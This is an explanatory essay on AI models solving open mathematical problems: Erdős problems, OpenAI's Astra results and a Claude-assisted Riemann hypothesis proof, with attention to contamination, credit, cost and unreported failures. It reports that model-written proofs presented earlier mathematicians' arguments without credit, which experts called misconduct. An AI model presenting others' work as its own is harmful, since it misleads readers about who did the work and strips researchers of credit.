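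The search was useful because ten entries in the catalogue had the wrong status, and anyone working on one of them might have lost months. Keyword searches are bad at finding existing solutions because two fields can use different words for the same object. Bubeck and colleagues, who include Sellke, argue that GPT-5 does better because it can match the underlying concepts, and they present the Erdős finds in a chapter on literature search. The Decoder reports that Terence Tao saw this kind of work as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics at the time.

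The same mistake soon happened again, on a smaller scale. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from an OpenAI model. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human. Within hours, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had solved it. Barreto admitted the mistake, asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder, and said he had now "fallen for this twice", Quanta Magazine reports. Ten days later the pair had a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

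### The Gemini study of 700 problems

Feng and colleagues already knew about the 1977 paper, because Aletheia had turned it up earlier that December. The agent is built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. From 2 to 9 December 2025 the team ran it on the 700 Erdős problems that the catalogue then listed as open, and then counted what survived each round of checking:

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Problems tried | 700 |
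| Answers that Aletheia's own verifier passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Mathematically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new, first version of the study | 5 |
| Apparently new, later version | 4 |

Of the 200 graded answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were correct, but 50 of them addressed a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Some of those problem statements were missing a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers. More often, Aletheia had misinterpreted a technical term because nobody had told it which conventions the website uses.

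The remaining 13 took the most work. The team found it harder to establish whether a solution was already in the literature than to check whether it was correct. At one stage they thought nine of the solutions were new. By the time they posted the study, further searching and private consultation with outside experts had cut this to five, and the other eight were known to be in the literature. The later version counts four as new and nine as already in the literature, and it no longer lists problem 935 among the partial solutions. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty, which seems right, since every revision so far has lowered the number of new solutions.

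Aletheia completely solved two open problems, 652 and 1051, out of at most 691, or about 0.3%. Dividing 13 by 700 gives 1.9%, but this overstates the rate at which it proves open problems. Nine of the 13 problems were not open, so they should be removed from both numbers. Two of the four new solutions, to problems 654 and 1040, answer only part of the problem.

Even 0.3% is only a rough success rate, because nobody knows how many of the other problems also have a forgotten solution, or are so badly stated that a solution would mean nothing. People also didn't grade the 488 answers that the verifier filtered out, and if some of those were correct, the agent was better than its score. The study does give a good idea of the labour involved, since people had to grade 200 answers to find four that seemed new. Feng and colleagues published the counts for every stage on Tao's advice, and point out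 that claims about AI speeding up science usually leave out the time people spend on wrong answers and literature searches.

Their experts thought that none of the four remaining solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that the right specialist could have solved any of the four problems easily. Problem 1051 came closest to being interesting, and people working with the AI later extended its solution into a paper.

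### From a copied proof to a new combination

If a solution was in the text that a model learned from, the model may be recalling it, and success then shows little about what it would do on a problem without a published solution. This is contamination. It comes in degrees, and a model can also lean heavily on earlier work without any solution having existed. The Erdős problems supply an example of each degree:

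| What the literature already held | Problem | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The solution itself | 333 | Erdős's 1977 paper |
| Nearly the same problem, in another setting | 397 | A 2012 Chinese contest |
| A theorem that gives the answer almost at once | 652 | A result by Pach and Sharir |
| A close model for the argument | 728 | Earlier work by Carl Pomerance |
| The result, but with a different proof | 281 | The AI's proof was unlike the earlier ones |
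| The techniques, but apparently no similar argument | 1051 | Related papers had not settled the problem |

Problem 397 concerns the numbers B(n) that count the ways to choose n objects from 2n, so that B(1) = 2, B(2) = 6 and B(3) = 20. It asks whether there are only finitely many equations between two products of these numbers in which no number appears twice. One such equation is

B(2) × B(6) × B(49) = B(3) × B(4) × B(50)

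and it belongs to an infinite family, so the answer is no. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle later found the same one. Then it emerged that the question was a variant of a problem from the 2012 test that selected China's olympiad team. Contest problems and their solutions circulate widely online, so a model could easily have learned from this one. Feng and colleagues concluded that resolving an open Erdős problem "can be almost a triviality".

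For problem 652, Aletheia did have to connect the question to a known theorem. Each of n points in the plane has some number of different distances to the other points, and the points are ranked from the fewest distances to the most. The question is whether the number for the k-th point, divided by √n, must grow without limit as k grows. If the first k points all have few distances, then few circles are needed around each of them, one for every distance, and every other point lies on k of these circles. Pach and Sharir had proved a limit on how often points and curves can meet, and Aletheia applied it to show that the ratio grows at least like the fourth root of k.

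That takes only a few lines once someone thinks of drawing the circles. But Aletheia cited a 1992 theorem that the team couldn't find, and gave the wrong exponents, so they had to substitute the real theorem.

After the first announcements about problem 281, people found that the existing literature made the result redundant. Feng and colleagues still count it as an autonomous resolution. The result added much less to knowledge than people had first thought, but the proof differs from the published ones, which is decent evidence that the model did more than recall.

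Problem 1051 is whether the sum of the fractions 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) must be irrational when a₁ < a₂ < … is a sequence of whole numbers that grows at least roughly as fast as repeated squaring. Aletheia's proof starts from the assumption that the sum is a fraction with denominator q. Multiplying the part of the sum from the n-th term onwards by q and by the first n numbers of the sequence then gives a positive whole number, so that part can't be too small. But the same assumption forces the sequence to grow so regularly that this part is too small, which is a contradiction. Looking at the tail of a sum in this way is a classical idea, but Feng and colleagues could see no earlier argument that directly inspired this one.

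A proof's place on this scale is hard to judge from outside. For three problems whose solutions were later found in the literature, Feng and colleagues read through Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had retrieved the published solution directly. This rules out lookup during the run, but the model may still have absorbed the solution in training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

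Testing a model on a result newer than its training data gives better evidence. Sébastien Bubeck tested GPT-5 Pro on a paper about gradient descent, a method for finding a function's lowest point by repeatedly stepping downhill. The first version of the paper proved a property for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the function can bend, and the second version raised the limit to 1.75/L, the best possible. Bubeck gave the model only the first version. It reached 1.5/L without a web search, and its proof was quite different from the one in the second version. Its lower limit also suggests that it hadn't copied the published one.

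### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

By the summer of 2026 the problems were harder and the disputes about novelty had changed. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of its next model, Astra:

- Sphere packing: better upper limits on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions.
- Codes: exponentially better bounds on how many strings of 0s and 1s can all differ from one another in a given number of places.
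- Non-sofic groups: a proof that they exist.
- Connes's rigidity conjecture: a disproof of the claim that, for certain groups, an algebra built from the group determines the group.
- Arithmetic circuits: better lower bounds on the work needed to compute the permanent.
- Quantum parallel repetition: a proof that the chance of winning many copies of certain two-player games at once falls exponentially with the number of copies.
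- Closest vector problem: a proof that finding the nearest point of a high-dimensional grid is hard even approximately, a question related to cryptography.
- Ehrhart's volume conjecture: the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it.
- Multicolour Ramsey numbers: a much larger lower bound for triangles, which resolves Erdős problem 183.
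- Extremal graph theory: results on two conjectures about networks, which resolve Erdős problems 146 and 180.

The entries on sphere packing, codes and arithmetic circuits are partial results because they improve bounds without settling the underlying questions. OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success.

OpenAI at first stated in its press release that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Specialists who read the nearly 250-page paper disagreed, Scientific American reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognised a central argument of the sphere-packing proof from a 2016 paper he had written with a collaborator. The new paper presented the argument as its own. Miller called the pattern "completely systematic" and said it pointed to research misconduct.

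The complaint about the result on non-sofic groups was milder. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, like the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if permutations of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy. For more than 25 years, nobody knew of a group without this property. The result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge until he and some colleagues traced its key step to ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019.

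According to the Rényi Institute (2026), where the mathematician Gábor Kun works, Kun had already shown that networks imitating certain groups split, after a small change, into separate well-connected pieces. He and Andreas Thom of Dresden had also shown that an imitation consisting of a single such piece imposes strong conditions on other groups linked to it. By the institute's account, Astra's argument added a way to match the separate pieces and extract a single one, so that the Kun–Thom theorem applied. The argument then uses a group that violates the conditions, which gives a contradiction.

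The institute also notes that OpenAI's manuscript names both earlier theorems as the main inputs to this part of the proof. That makes Scientific American's charge of improper citation look weaker here than for sphere packing. Fournier-Facio himself said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper, and he blamed a "big PR machine" for the rest. A reader would have taken the original sentence to mean that people were stuck, and the 2019 paper suggests they weren't. One could still defend the sentence by stressing "main result", since neither earlier paper had produced a non-sofic group.

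OpenAI changed the wording. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness, met "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians", and planned small updates to the paper.

The non-sofic proof also raised the possibility of contamination that a literature search can't detect. Thom and a colleague had discussed the matching problem with ChatGPT in the preceding months. Thom asked OpenAI whether those conversations had been training data or had been available to the model while it worked. Sellke answered "that did not happen", according to the email that Thom published and The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* reproduces. Thom later called the answer misleading, and OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts when Notebookcheck's *Plainly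 dishonest* covered them. No public evidence shows that the conversations played a part, and the published theorems already pointed towards this route, but only OpenAI has the records that could settle the question.

### Human proofs also recombine known ideas

Scientific American described Astra's strength as patience in assembling pieces, without a profound intellectual leap. One objection is that most human proofs are also assembled from known pieces. Mathematicians read each other's papers to reuse the ideas, and they don't think less of a theorem because someone else proved its lemmas first.

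As a defence of the results, this is mostly right, and the specialists' own reactions bear it out.

Thom, whose theorem the non-sofic argument uses, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". He and Kun have since strengthened part of it, and Fournier-Facio has constructed another non-sofic group with additional properties, according to MathWorld. This follow-up work suggests that they consider the result more than a rearrangement of earlier work.

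Henry Yuen's reaction is informative because he had worked on the quantum games problem for years. In 2016 he proved that the chance of winning many copies at once falls at a polynomial rate, but left open whether it falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that Astra's proof starts where his paper stopped and overcomes the limits of his strategy with techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know "in some collective fashion". A month earlier he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem, with little progress. The ideas needed for the proof were therefore available to both Yuen and an earlier model, but neither had combined them.

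Results from a second model are also some evidence against a single hidden source for the proofs. Levent Alpöge gave the ten problems to Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Alpöge's comment that Ehrhart's conjecture was the only one where both models had found essentially the same argument. If the models had memorised published proofs, their arguments would probably overlap more. However, the five don't include sphere packing or non-sofic groups, so the comparison provides no evidence about the two disputed cases.

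The objection doesn't resolve the problem of credit. Human authors who reuse an idea have to say where they got it, and a model may be unable to. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who examined the unit distance disproof in May, found very similar ideas in the literature that the AI had not credited. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, she says that a human who knew of those results and left them out would be guilty of "professional malpractice". A company that publishes a model's proof can search the literature itself, as Feng and colleagues did before posting theirs.

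A proof that combines existing results is also limited evidence of how an AI system would do on other problems. The non-sofic proof needed one theorem from 2016 and another from 2019. Astra found the step that joined them, which people had not found in seven years, but we can't tell from the proof whether Astra would have made any progress without Kun and Thom's work.

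## How much was done by people, prompts and computing power

The headline "AI solves famous problem" would fit both an amateur who typed a single prompt and a specialist who spent weeks steering a model towards an idea. Both can end up with a correct and new proof, but in the second case the specialist supplied some of the ability. The two cases may also differ by a factor of thousands in the computing power used.

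### Where people can contribute

- Choosing the problem: OpenAI's staff did this when they moved agents to Navier–Stokes. A choice can also carry information. When Levent Alpöge gave Claude the ten problems that OpenAI had just announced, his prompt was generic, but he already knew that they were within reach of an AI system.
- Framing it: someone has to state the problem precisely and settle the conventions. Aletheia misread many Erdős problems for want of such help.
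- Suggesting a method: a hint can be three words long and still contain the hardest idea in the proof.
- Picking from many outputs: the team that ran Aletheia sorted its answers by hand.
- Repairing gaps: the same team corrected the citation in its answer to problem 652.
- Writing up: mathematicians did this for the unit distance disproof.

Help with choosing the problem, framing it or picking a method can make a proof easier to find. Selecting, repairing and writing up the answers happen afterwards, so they don't help the model find anything, but they can make the model look more reliable than it was.

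### A scale of AI contribution

One online tracker of AI results in mathematics sorts them into three grades, which are roughly these:

- AI-discovered: the model came up with the central argument or object, and people checked it and wrote it up.
- AI co-developed: people led the work, but the model supplied essential steps that one can point to, such as a key lemma.
- AI-assisted: people found the proof, and the model gave substantial help, for instance by writing search programs or checking drafts.

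The grade depends on who had the main ideas, not on who chose the problem or how much computing the model used. A proof from one chat session and a proof from 10,000 agents can therefore both count as AI-discovered. The scale is easy to apply to Erdős problem 1196 but much harder to apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

### Erdős problem 1196: one prompt and 80 minutes

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers with exactly two prime factors (4, 6, 9, 10 and so on). One way to measure such a set is to add up 1/(n log n) over its members n. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least x, this sum is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as x grows.

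Liam Price, the amateur who had worked with Kevin Barreto on problems 333 and 728, tried the question in spring 2026, after mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years. He gave GPT-5.4 Pro the problem statement "without other information", according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The model found a proof in about 80 minutes and wrote it up as a paper in another 30, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. heise online's *Creative solution* adds that Price used a single prompt and didn't know which problem he had solved.

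The method relies on a chain of random steps from large numbers down to small ones. At each step, the chain divides the current number n by one of its prime-power divisors. It picks a power of the prime p with probability log p / log n. From 12, for example, it can go to three places:

- to 6 (dividing by 2), with probability log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.28
- to 3 (dividing by 4), also with probability 0.28
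- to 4 (dividing by 3), with probability log 3 / log 12 ≈ 0.44

These add up to 1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, so log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3. Every number the chain reaches divides all the earlier ones, so the chain can visit a primitive set at most once. With a suitable starting point far above x, it visits each number n in the relevant range with probability close to 1/(n log n). Adding up these probabilities over a primitive set gives the average number of visits to the set, which can't exceed 1. This gives the conjectured bound.

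Jared Lichtman of Stanford called the proof a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. Terence Tao wrote that it revealed a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes.

This result is AI-discovered on the scale above. The wording of the prompt still matters, since a prompt that also says a short proof exists gives the model more help than a bare statement of the problem. But the prompt is unlikely to have contained the main idea, because the specialists didn't have it and Price didn't know what he was looking at.

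People did more work once the proof existed. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), Alexeev, Barreto and six colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, set out to digest and document the developments around the problem. Their paper is a better guide to the mathematics than the model's first draft, but the draft is better evidence of what GPT-5.4 Pro can do.

### The Riemann hypothesis: weeks of joint work

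The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the complex number s has real part above 1. A standard method extends the function to other values of s. The hypothesis is that, apart from at the negative even numbers, the function equals zero only where s has real part 1/2.

These zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. The integral of 1/log t from 2 to x approximates the number of primes up to x. When x is one million, the integral is about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is one million.

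Alpöge announced the proof in a short note on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note at length. Alpöge had chosen the problem and was trying to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a toy setting, a much simpler version of the problem. He writes that he guided the work to "the right situation analogous to that toy setting", and from there "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

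The argument builds on a method Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. The method is to construct a polynomial, not zero everywhere, with a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated 50 times, there are at most 20 solutions. Without the repeats, the upper bound would be 1,000.

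The obstacle to using Stepanov's method for the Riemann hypothesis was that the method detects repeated zeros by differentiating a polynomial, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for getting around this. Claude proposed imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that carry very symmetric functions from one setting to another. The length of the chain grows as the square root of the length of the sum over primes.

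The proof also drew on a competitor's result and on a number theorist who could see how to use it. The timeline in Alpöge's note starts on 6 October with a determinant, related to Stepanov's method, that OpenAI had announced that day, and ends 41 days later with the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

The label "AI co-developed" fits this history best, because Alpöge chose the approach before Claude took the lead. It probably understates Claude's contribution, since Claude supplied the idea that made the approach work. Maier notes that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Alpöge is therefore unlikely to have supplied most of it.

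Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points out that Alpöge didn't just type "Solve Riemann" and wait, and concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone. The observation is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a success with guidance can't show what would have happened without any.

An earlier attempt with much less guidance is more relevant. In the summer, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American reported that people contributed little beyond telling it to "believe in itself" and "keep going". Claude directed 60 copies of itself and tried 650 ideas that didn't work. It got a different result, on the share of the zeros that must have real part 1/2. The number theorist James Maynard saw no way to get from those approaches to the full hypothesis.

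This supports Marcus a little, but the attempt predates the determinant that OpenAI announced in October, and Anthropic may have used a weaker version of Claude. A fair test would give the same model the same literature and budget, once with Alpöge's suggestions and once without.

The division of credit also depends heavily on Alpöge's account. He works for Anthropic, and the announcement came a day after the company's stock-market debut, though he has said the cynical reading of the timing is false. He gives up some personal credit by praising Claude, which makes his account more believable, but the praise also helps his employer. A log of his exchanges with Claude would be better evidence than inferences from his motives.

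### How people checked the Riemann proof

This uncertainty doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more than all the Lean code people had ever written. Alpöge also had a prose draft of more than 250,000 pages but thought it too unreadable to publish.

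The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. The certification covers both the formal statement and the proof, and it rests on four checks:

- The statement is Mathlib's own definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
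- Comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof, which is especially reassuring after the kernel bug in July. All the checkers worked from a data-only export of the proof.

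Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check on the university's computers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that all the files compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four state the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function used to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ... The independent kernel nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems and found no errors.

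Lean's kernel had accepted every file separately by 22 November, but some of the slowest checks were still running because a run over the whole exported proof takes many hours at this size. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a shorter proof of the same five theorems, rewritten in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein ran Comparator and six kernels on the compact edition in five hours, and all of them accepted it. He ran Comparator without its sandbox, which his computers don't allow, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the check inside a sandbox and got the same result.

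The rewritten proof is less than 1% as long as the original, so the original's 17 million lines are a poor measure of how much mathematics the theorem requires or how much Claude contributed.

People still have a lot of work to do to understand the proof. With help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, Rubinstein has been writing a guide for readers trained in classical number theory. The 265-page draft of 22 November deduced the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen assumptions, none of which it proved outright. The Lean code contains the proof, but at that stage nobody could explain it from start to finish.

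### Three meanings of cost

Suppose a company gives its model five runs at each of 50 open problems, at $100 a run. The model solves five of the problems, each in only one of the five runs.

| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per successful run | $100 | Only the run that found the proof |
| Price per problem tried | $500 | All five runs on an average problem |
| Training cost | Separate | Building the model before any of the runs |

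The company spent $25,000 in total, or $5,000 per solution, though it could truthfully announce that its model solved an open problem for $100. The $5,000 is the price per problem tried divided by the success rate, and a mathematician would need to budget that much for each further solution of the same kind.

Published figures mix these meanings. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the release of 6 October, states that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This average covers only results, so it leaves out problems on which the model made no progress. FrontierMath Erdős, by contrast, applies its $300 limit to each problem tried, solved or not.

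Elapsed time is also a poor measure of cost when many agents work at once. Price's 80 minutes were for one chat session. If 10,000 agents ran for 80 minutes, the elapsed time would be the same, but the total would be about 13,000 hours of agent work.

Training cost is harder to assign to any one result. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that the company began training its new internal model on 28 August, and that by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems besides Navier–Stokes. One could assign the whole cost to Navier–Stokes, spread it over 100 results, or count most of it as the cost of a general product that would have existed anyway. The training cost hardly matters to a mathematician with access to the finished model, but it matters a great deal to a university or government that wants to know what it would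 take to build such a system itself.

### What an announcement should disclose

Two documents from 2026 set out what mathematicians expect. The first, the London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), grew out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands. It says individual researchers should disclose their use of AI tools, take responsibility for the correctness of their results, and cite earlier work properly.

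These rules suit a mathematician who used a model and understands the result, but they are harder to apply when a company has a proof that none of its staff can follow. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, wrote its recommendations partly for such cases.

AGMAI has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Melanie Matchett Wood. It formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an external advisory board and they decided to create an independent group instead. They are not paid for the work. More than 600 people answered their survey on how AI companies should release results.

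AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) came out on 29 September, a week before OpenAI's October release. OpenAI said it had drawn on the recommendations, so the release shows how far a company was willing to go:

| What AGMAI recommends | What OpenAI did in October |
| --- | --- |
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts | Published prompts |
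| Publish the reasoning for each result, at least in summary | Published 10 summaries |
| State the time taken and the estimated computing cost | Estimated computing in terms of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Published Lean proofs of many results |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems attempted |

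This is far more than most earlier announcements offered. The biggest shortfall is in the reasoning, since the release has 722 manuscripts but only ten reasoning summaries. More summaries would help readers see whether the model started from a known theorem and how many failed approaches it tried first.

OpenAI's announcement gave no reason for stopping at ten. In 2024, when it launched its first reasoning model, o1, the company explained its general policy of not showing users the raw working. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the working for signs of misbehaviour. These are reasons to withhold the full text, but AGMAI asks only for summaries. On the repository, OpenAI said it was still exploring community-hosted alternatives.

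AGMAI and OpenAI disagree more deeply about whether the experiments should happen at all. AGMAI asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI replies that it needs such tests to develop better tools for science, and that it is working to release the model responsibly. Outside access would make claims about human help easier to check, because other people could run the same prompt and see the output.

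AGMAI also calls for each announcement to document how AI came to be used on that problem. For problem 1196, a few sentences and the prompt would be enough. For the Riemann hypothesis, the account would have to cover Alpöge's suggestions, the October determinant and the earlier attempt that ended in a different result. The reasons for hiding a model's raw working don't apply to most of this information, and they apply even less to a list of problems the model failed to solve.

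## How unreported failures distort an estimate of ability

Suppose a company tries its AI system on a thousand open problems, solves one and never mentions the other 999. If the proof is correct, it still shows that the system can produce such a proof, but readers can't tell from it how often the system succeeds, whether it would succeed again on the same problem, or how much the company spent on failures.

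Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes results such as the unit distance disproof as existence proofs. In mathematics, an existence proof shows that at least one object of some kind exists, but it may not show how many there are or where to find another. Epoch AI argues that estimating how common such AI results are requires a denominator, the number of problems tried.

Mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American in May that the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture "got lucky" and hit one of the cases where experts had tried and missed something. Nobody could confirm or refute that from a single proof. If the model could solve one such problem in a hundred, it was lucky on this one, but a company that tried several hundred should have expected at least one success.

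### Four filters between an attempt and a headline

A company that announces its model has solved ten open problems may not say how many the model tried. The success rate is 50% if it tried 20 problems, 5% if it tried 200 and 1% if it tried 1,000. The choice of problems can also distort the estimate. If the company picked 200 problems from a field of 1,000 because they looked within reach, and the model would have solved none of the other 800, its success rate is 5% on the chosen problems but only 1% across the field.

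The second filter is the number of attempts on each problem. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 3% chance of finding a proof in one session, the chance that at least one of 20 independent sessions succeeds is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. A company that ran all 20 and published only a successful one could truthfully write that the model found the proof in a single session, even though a user who ran one session would have only a 3% chance of getting it.

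The last two filters determine which results people announce and which announcements spread. In a January post on Mastodon, Tao (2026) explained why both favour successes. Someone whose AI tool makes no progress on an open problem has little incentive to report it, and a reported failure is less likely to spread widely than a success.

Failures are less likely than successes to be published, and published failures are less likely to reach a given reader. These two effects multiply. Suppose a system solves 10 of 200 problems, and its users publish all ten successes but only 19 of the 190 failures. If half of the success reports but only one of the 19 failure reports reach a particular reader, that reader sees five successes and one failure. The apparent success rate is then 83% when the true rate is 5%, even though every report is honest.

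Tao recommended a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that recorded both good and bad outcomes on open problems, including the Erdős problems. From its records, Tao estimated the true success rate on those problems at one or two percent, with the successes overwhelmingly among the easier ones. Because more than 600 of the problems were open, that rate still produced an impressive number of solutions.

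In the August essay, Tao added that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI ability is true with whether they want it to be true. That could act as another filter, since people may remember successes or failures better depending on whether they look forward to automated mathematics or dread it.

### Repeated attempts on the same problem

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ works well for dice, but it's doubtful for a model retrying the same problem. The problem is just as hard the second time, and the model's mathematical knowledge is unchanged. It may solve some problems on almost any run and others on none.

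Here are three invented systems, each tried on 100 problems. All three solve three problems on an average first run.

| Chance of success per run | Expected solutions after 1 run | Expected solutions after 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% on every problem | 3 | 46 |
| 30% on ten problems, zero on the rest | 3 | 10 |
| 100% on three problems, zero on the rest | 3 | 3 |

The formula, applied to the average chance of 3%, predicts 46 solutions for every system, but this is right only for the first. The second system can solve only ten problems and solves nearly all of them within 20 runs. The third solves no new problems after its first run.

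The formula overstates the gain whenever the problems differ in difficulty for the system, and the case of two runs shows why. On a problem with chance p, the chance of at least one success in two runs is 2p − p². Averaged over all the problems, this gives

2 × (average of p) − (average of p²)

Someone who knows only the average chance would instead calculate

2 × (average of p) − (average of p)²

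The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the second result is never smaller than the first. The gap between them is the variance of p, which measures how much p differs from problem to problem. For the second system in the table, the formula predicts 5.9 solutions after two runs, but the true figure is 5.1.

Real results look more like the lower rows of the table. For example, the same model resolved one conjecture in all six attempts that Adamczewski and Bloom report, but it never resolved most of the others.

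If problems vary this much, a record of failures also helps the next person who wants to try one. Suppose the second system has failed five times on some problem. That problem is now more likely to be one of the 90 that the system can't solve, and a sixth run has only about a 0.6% chance of succeeding. Someone who doesn't know about the five failures would estimate 3% and might pay for a run that isn't worth the money.

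Later attempts can also do better than the formula predicts if they build on earlier ones. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI encouraged different groups of agents to explore different approaches, then used the most useful insights from each group in follow-up prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts, so its work wasn't independent of the earlier attempts, and here the dependence helped. To use a number of attempts in the formula, one has to know whether they were fresh starts or stages of one long effort.

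### What OpenAI disclosed about the August results

When OpenAI announced its ten results on 1 August, it called them "a selection". It said that finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 at the prices of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it released the model's narration of how it had reached each one. The announcement didn't include the number of problems tried or the number of attempts on each.

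The programmer Simon Willison wrote the same day that there was no news on how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving. He also took the $2,000 to be the cost of each result, which made the successful work look ten times as expensive as OpenAI had stated.

Noam Brown of OpenAI disclosed some failures. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its next major model Astra* describes him as one of the researchers behind the reasoning technology that Astra uses. Brown wrote on X that "yes we did try other major problems without success", and that these included the Millennium Prize Problems. In Zvi's fuller quotation, Brown added that OpenAI hadn't spent a lot on each problem and could push the computing much further.

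Brown's voluntary disclosure is helpful because it shows that the denominator is larger than ten, though not whether it is 20 or 2,000. The comment about spending also matters, because a failure on a small budget is weak evidence that a problem is out of reach. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI had a proof for Navier–Stokes, with a stronger model and a far larger budget.

After Understanding AI published an article on the results, readers asked its author how many conjectures had failed. The author saw no good evidence on the base rate and guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. With ten successes, a 5% rate would mean 200 problems tried, and a 1% rate would mean 1,000. The author also thought that OpenAI had probably tried all the open Erdős problems, and pointed out that nine of Thomas Bloom's ten favourites were still unsolved at the time. Checking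 which problems remain unsolved is a sensible way to look for unreported failures, but an unsolved problem counts as a failure only if OpenAI tried it, and the author said only that it probably had.

A guess about how many problems OpenAI tried also changes the estimated cost per solution. The ten solutions cost about $200 each on average. If OpenAI spent as much on every problem it tried, each solution would have cost $4,000 if it tried 200 problems, or $20,000 if it tried 1,000. The real figure could be higher, because a run that finds a proof can stop early, while a failed run often continues until its budget is gone. But even $20,000 seems cheap for a result that specialists had wanted for decades, so the unreported number of attempts affects the cost estimate much more than the importance of the results.

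The word "selection" could also mean that Astra had solved more than ten problems and OpenAI published only the most striking ones. Counting only ten successes would then make the success rate look too low. Outsiders therefore don't know how many problems were tried or how many were solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI was more open about its October release, which covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed to the model.

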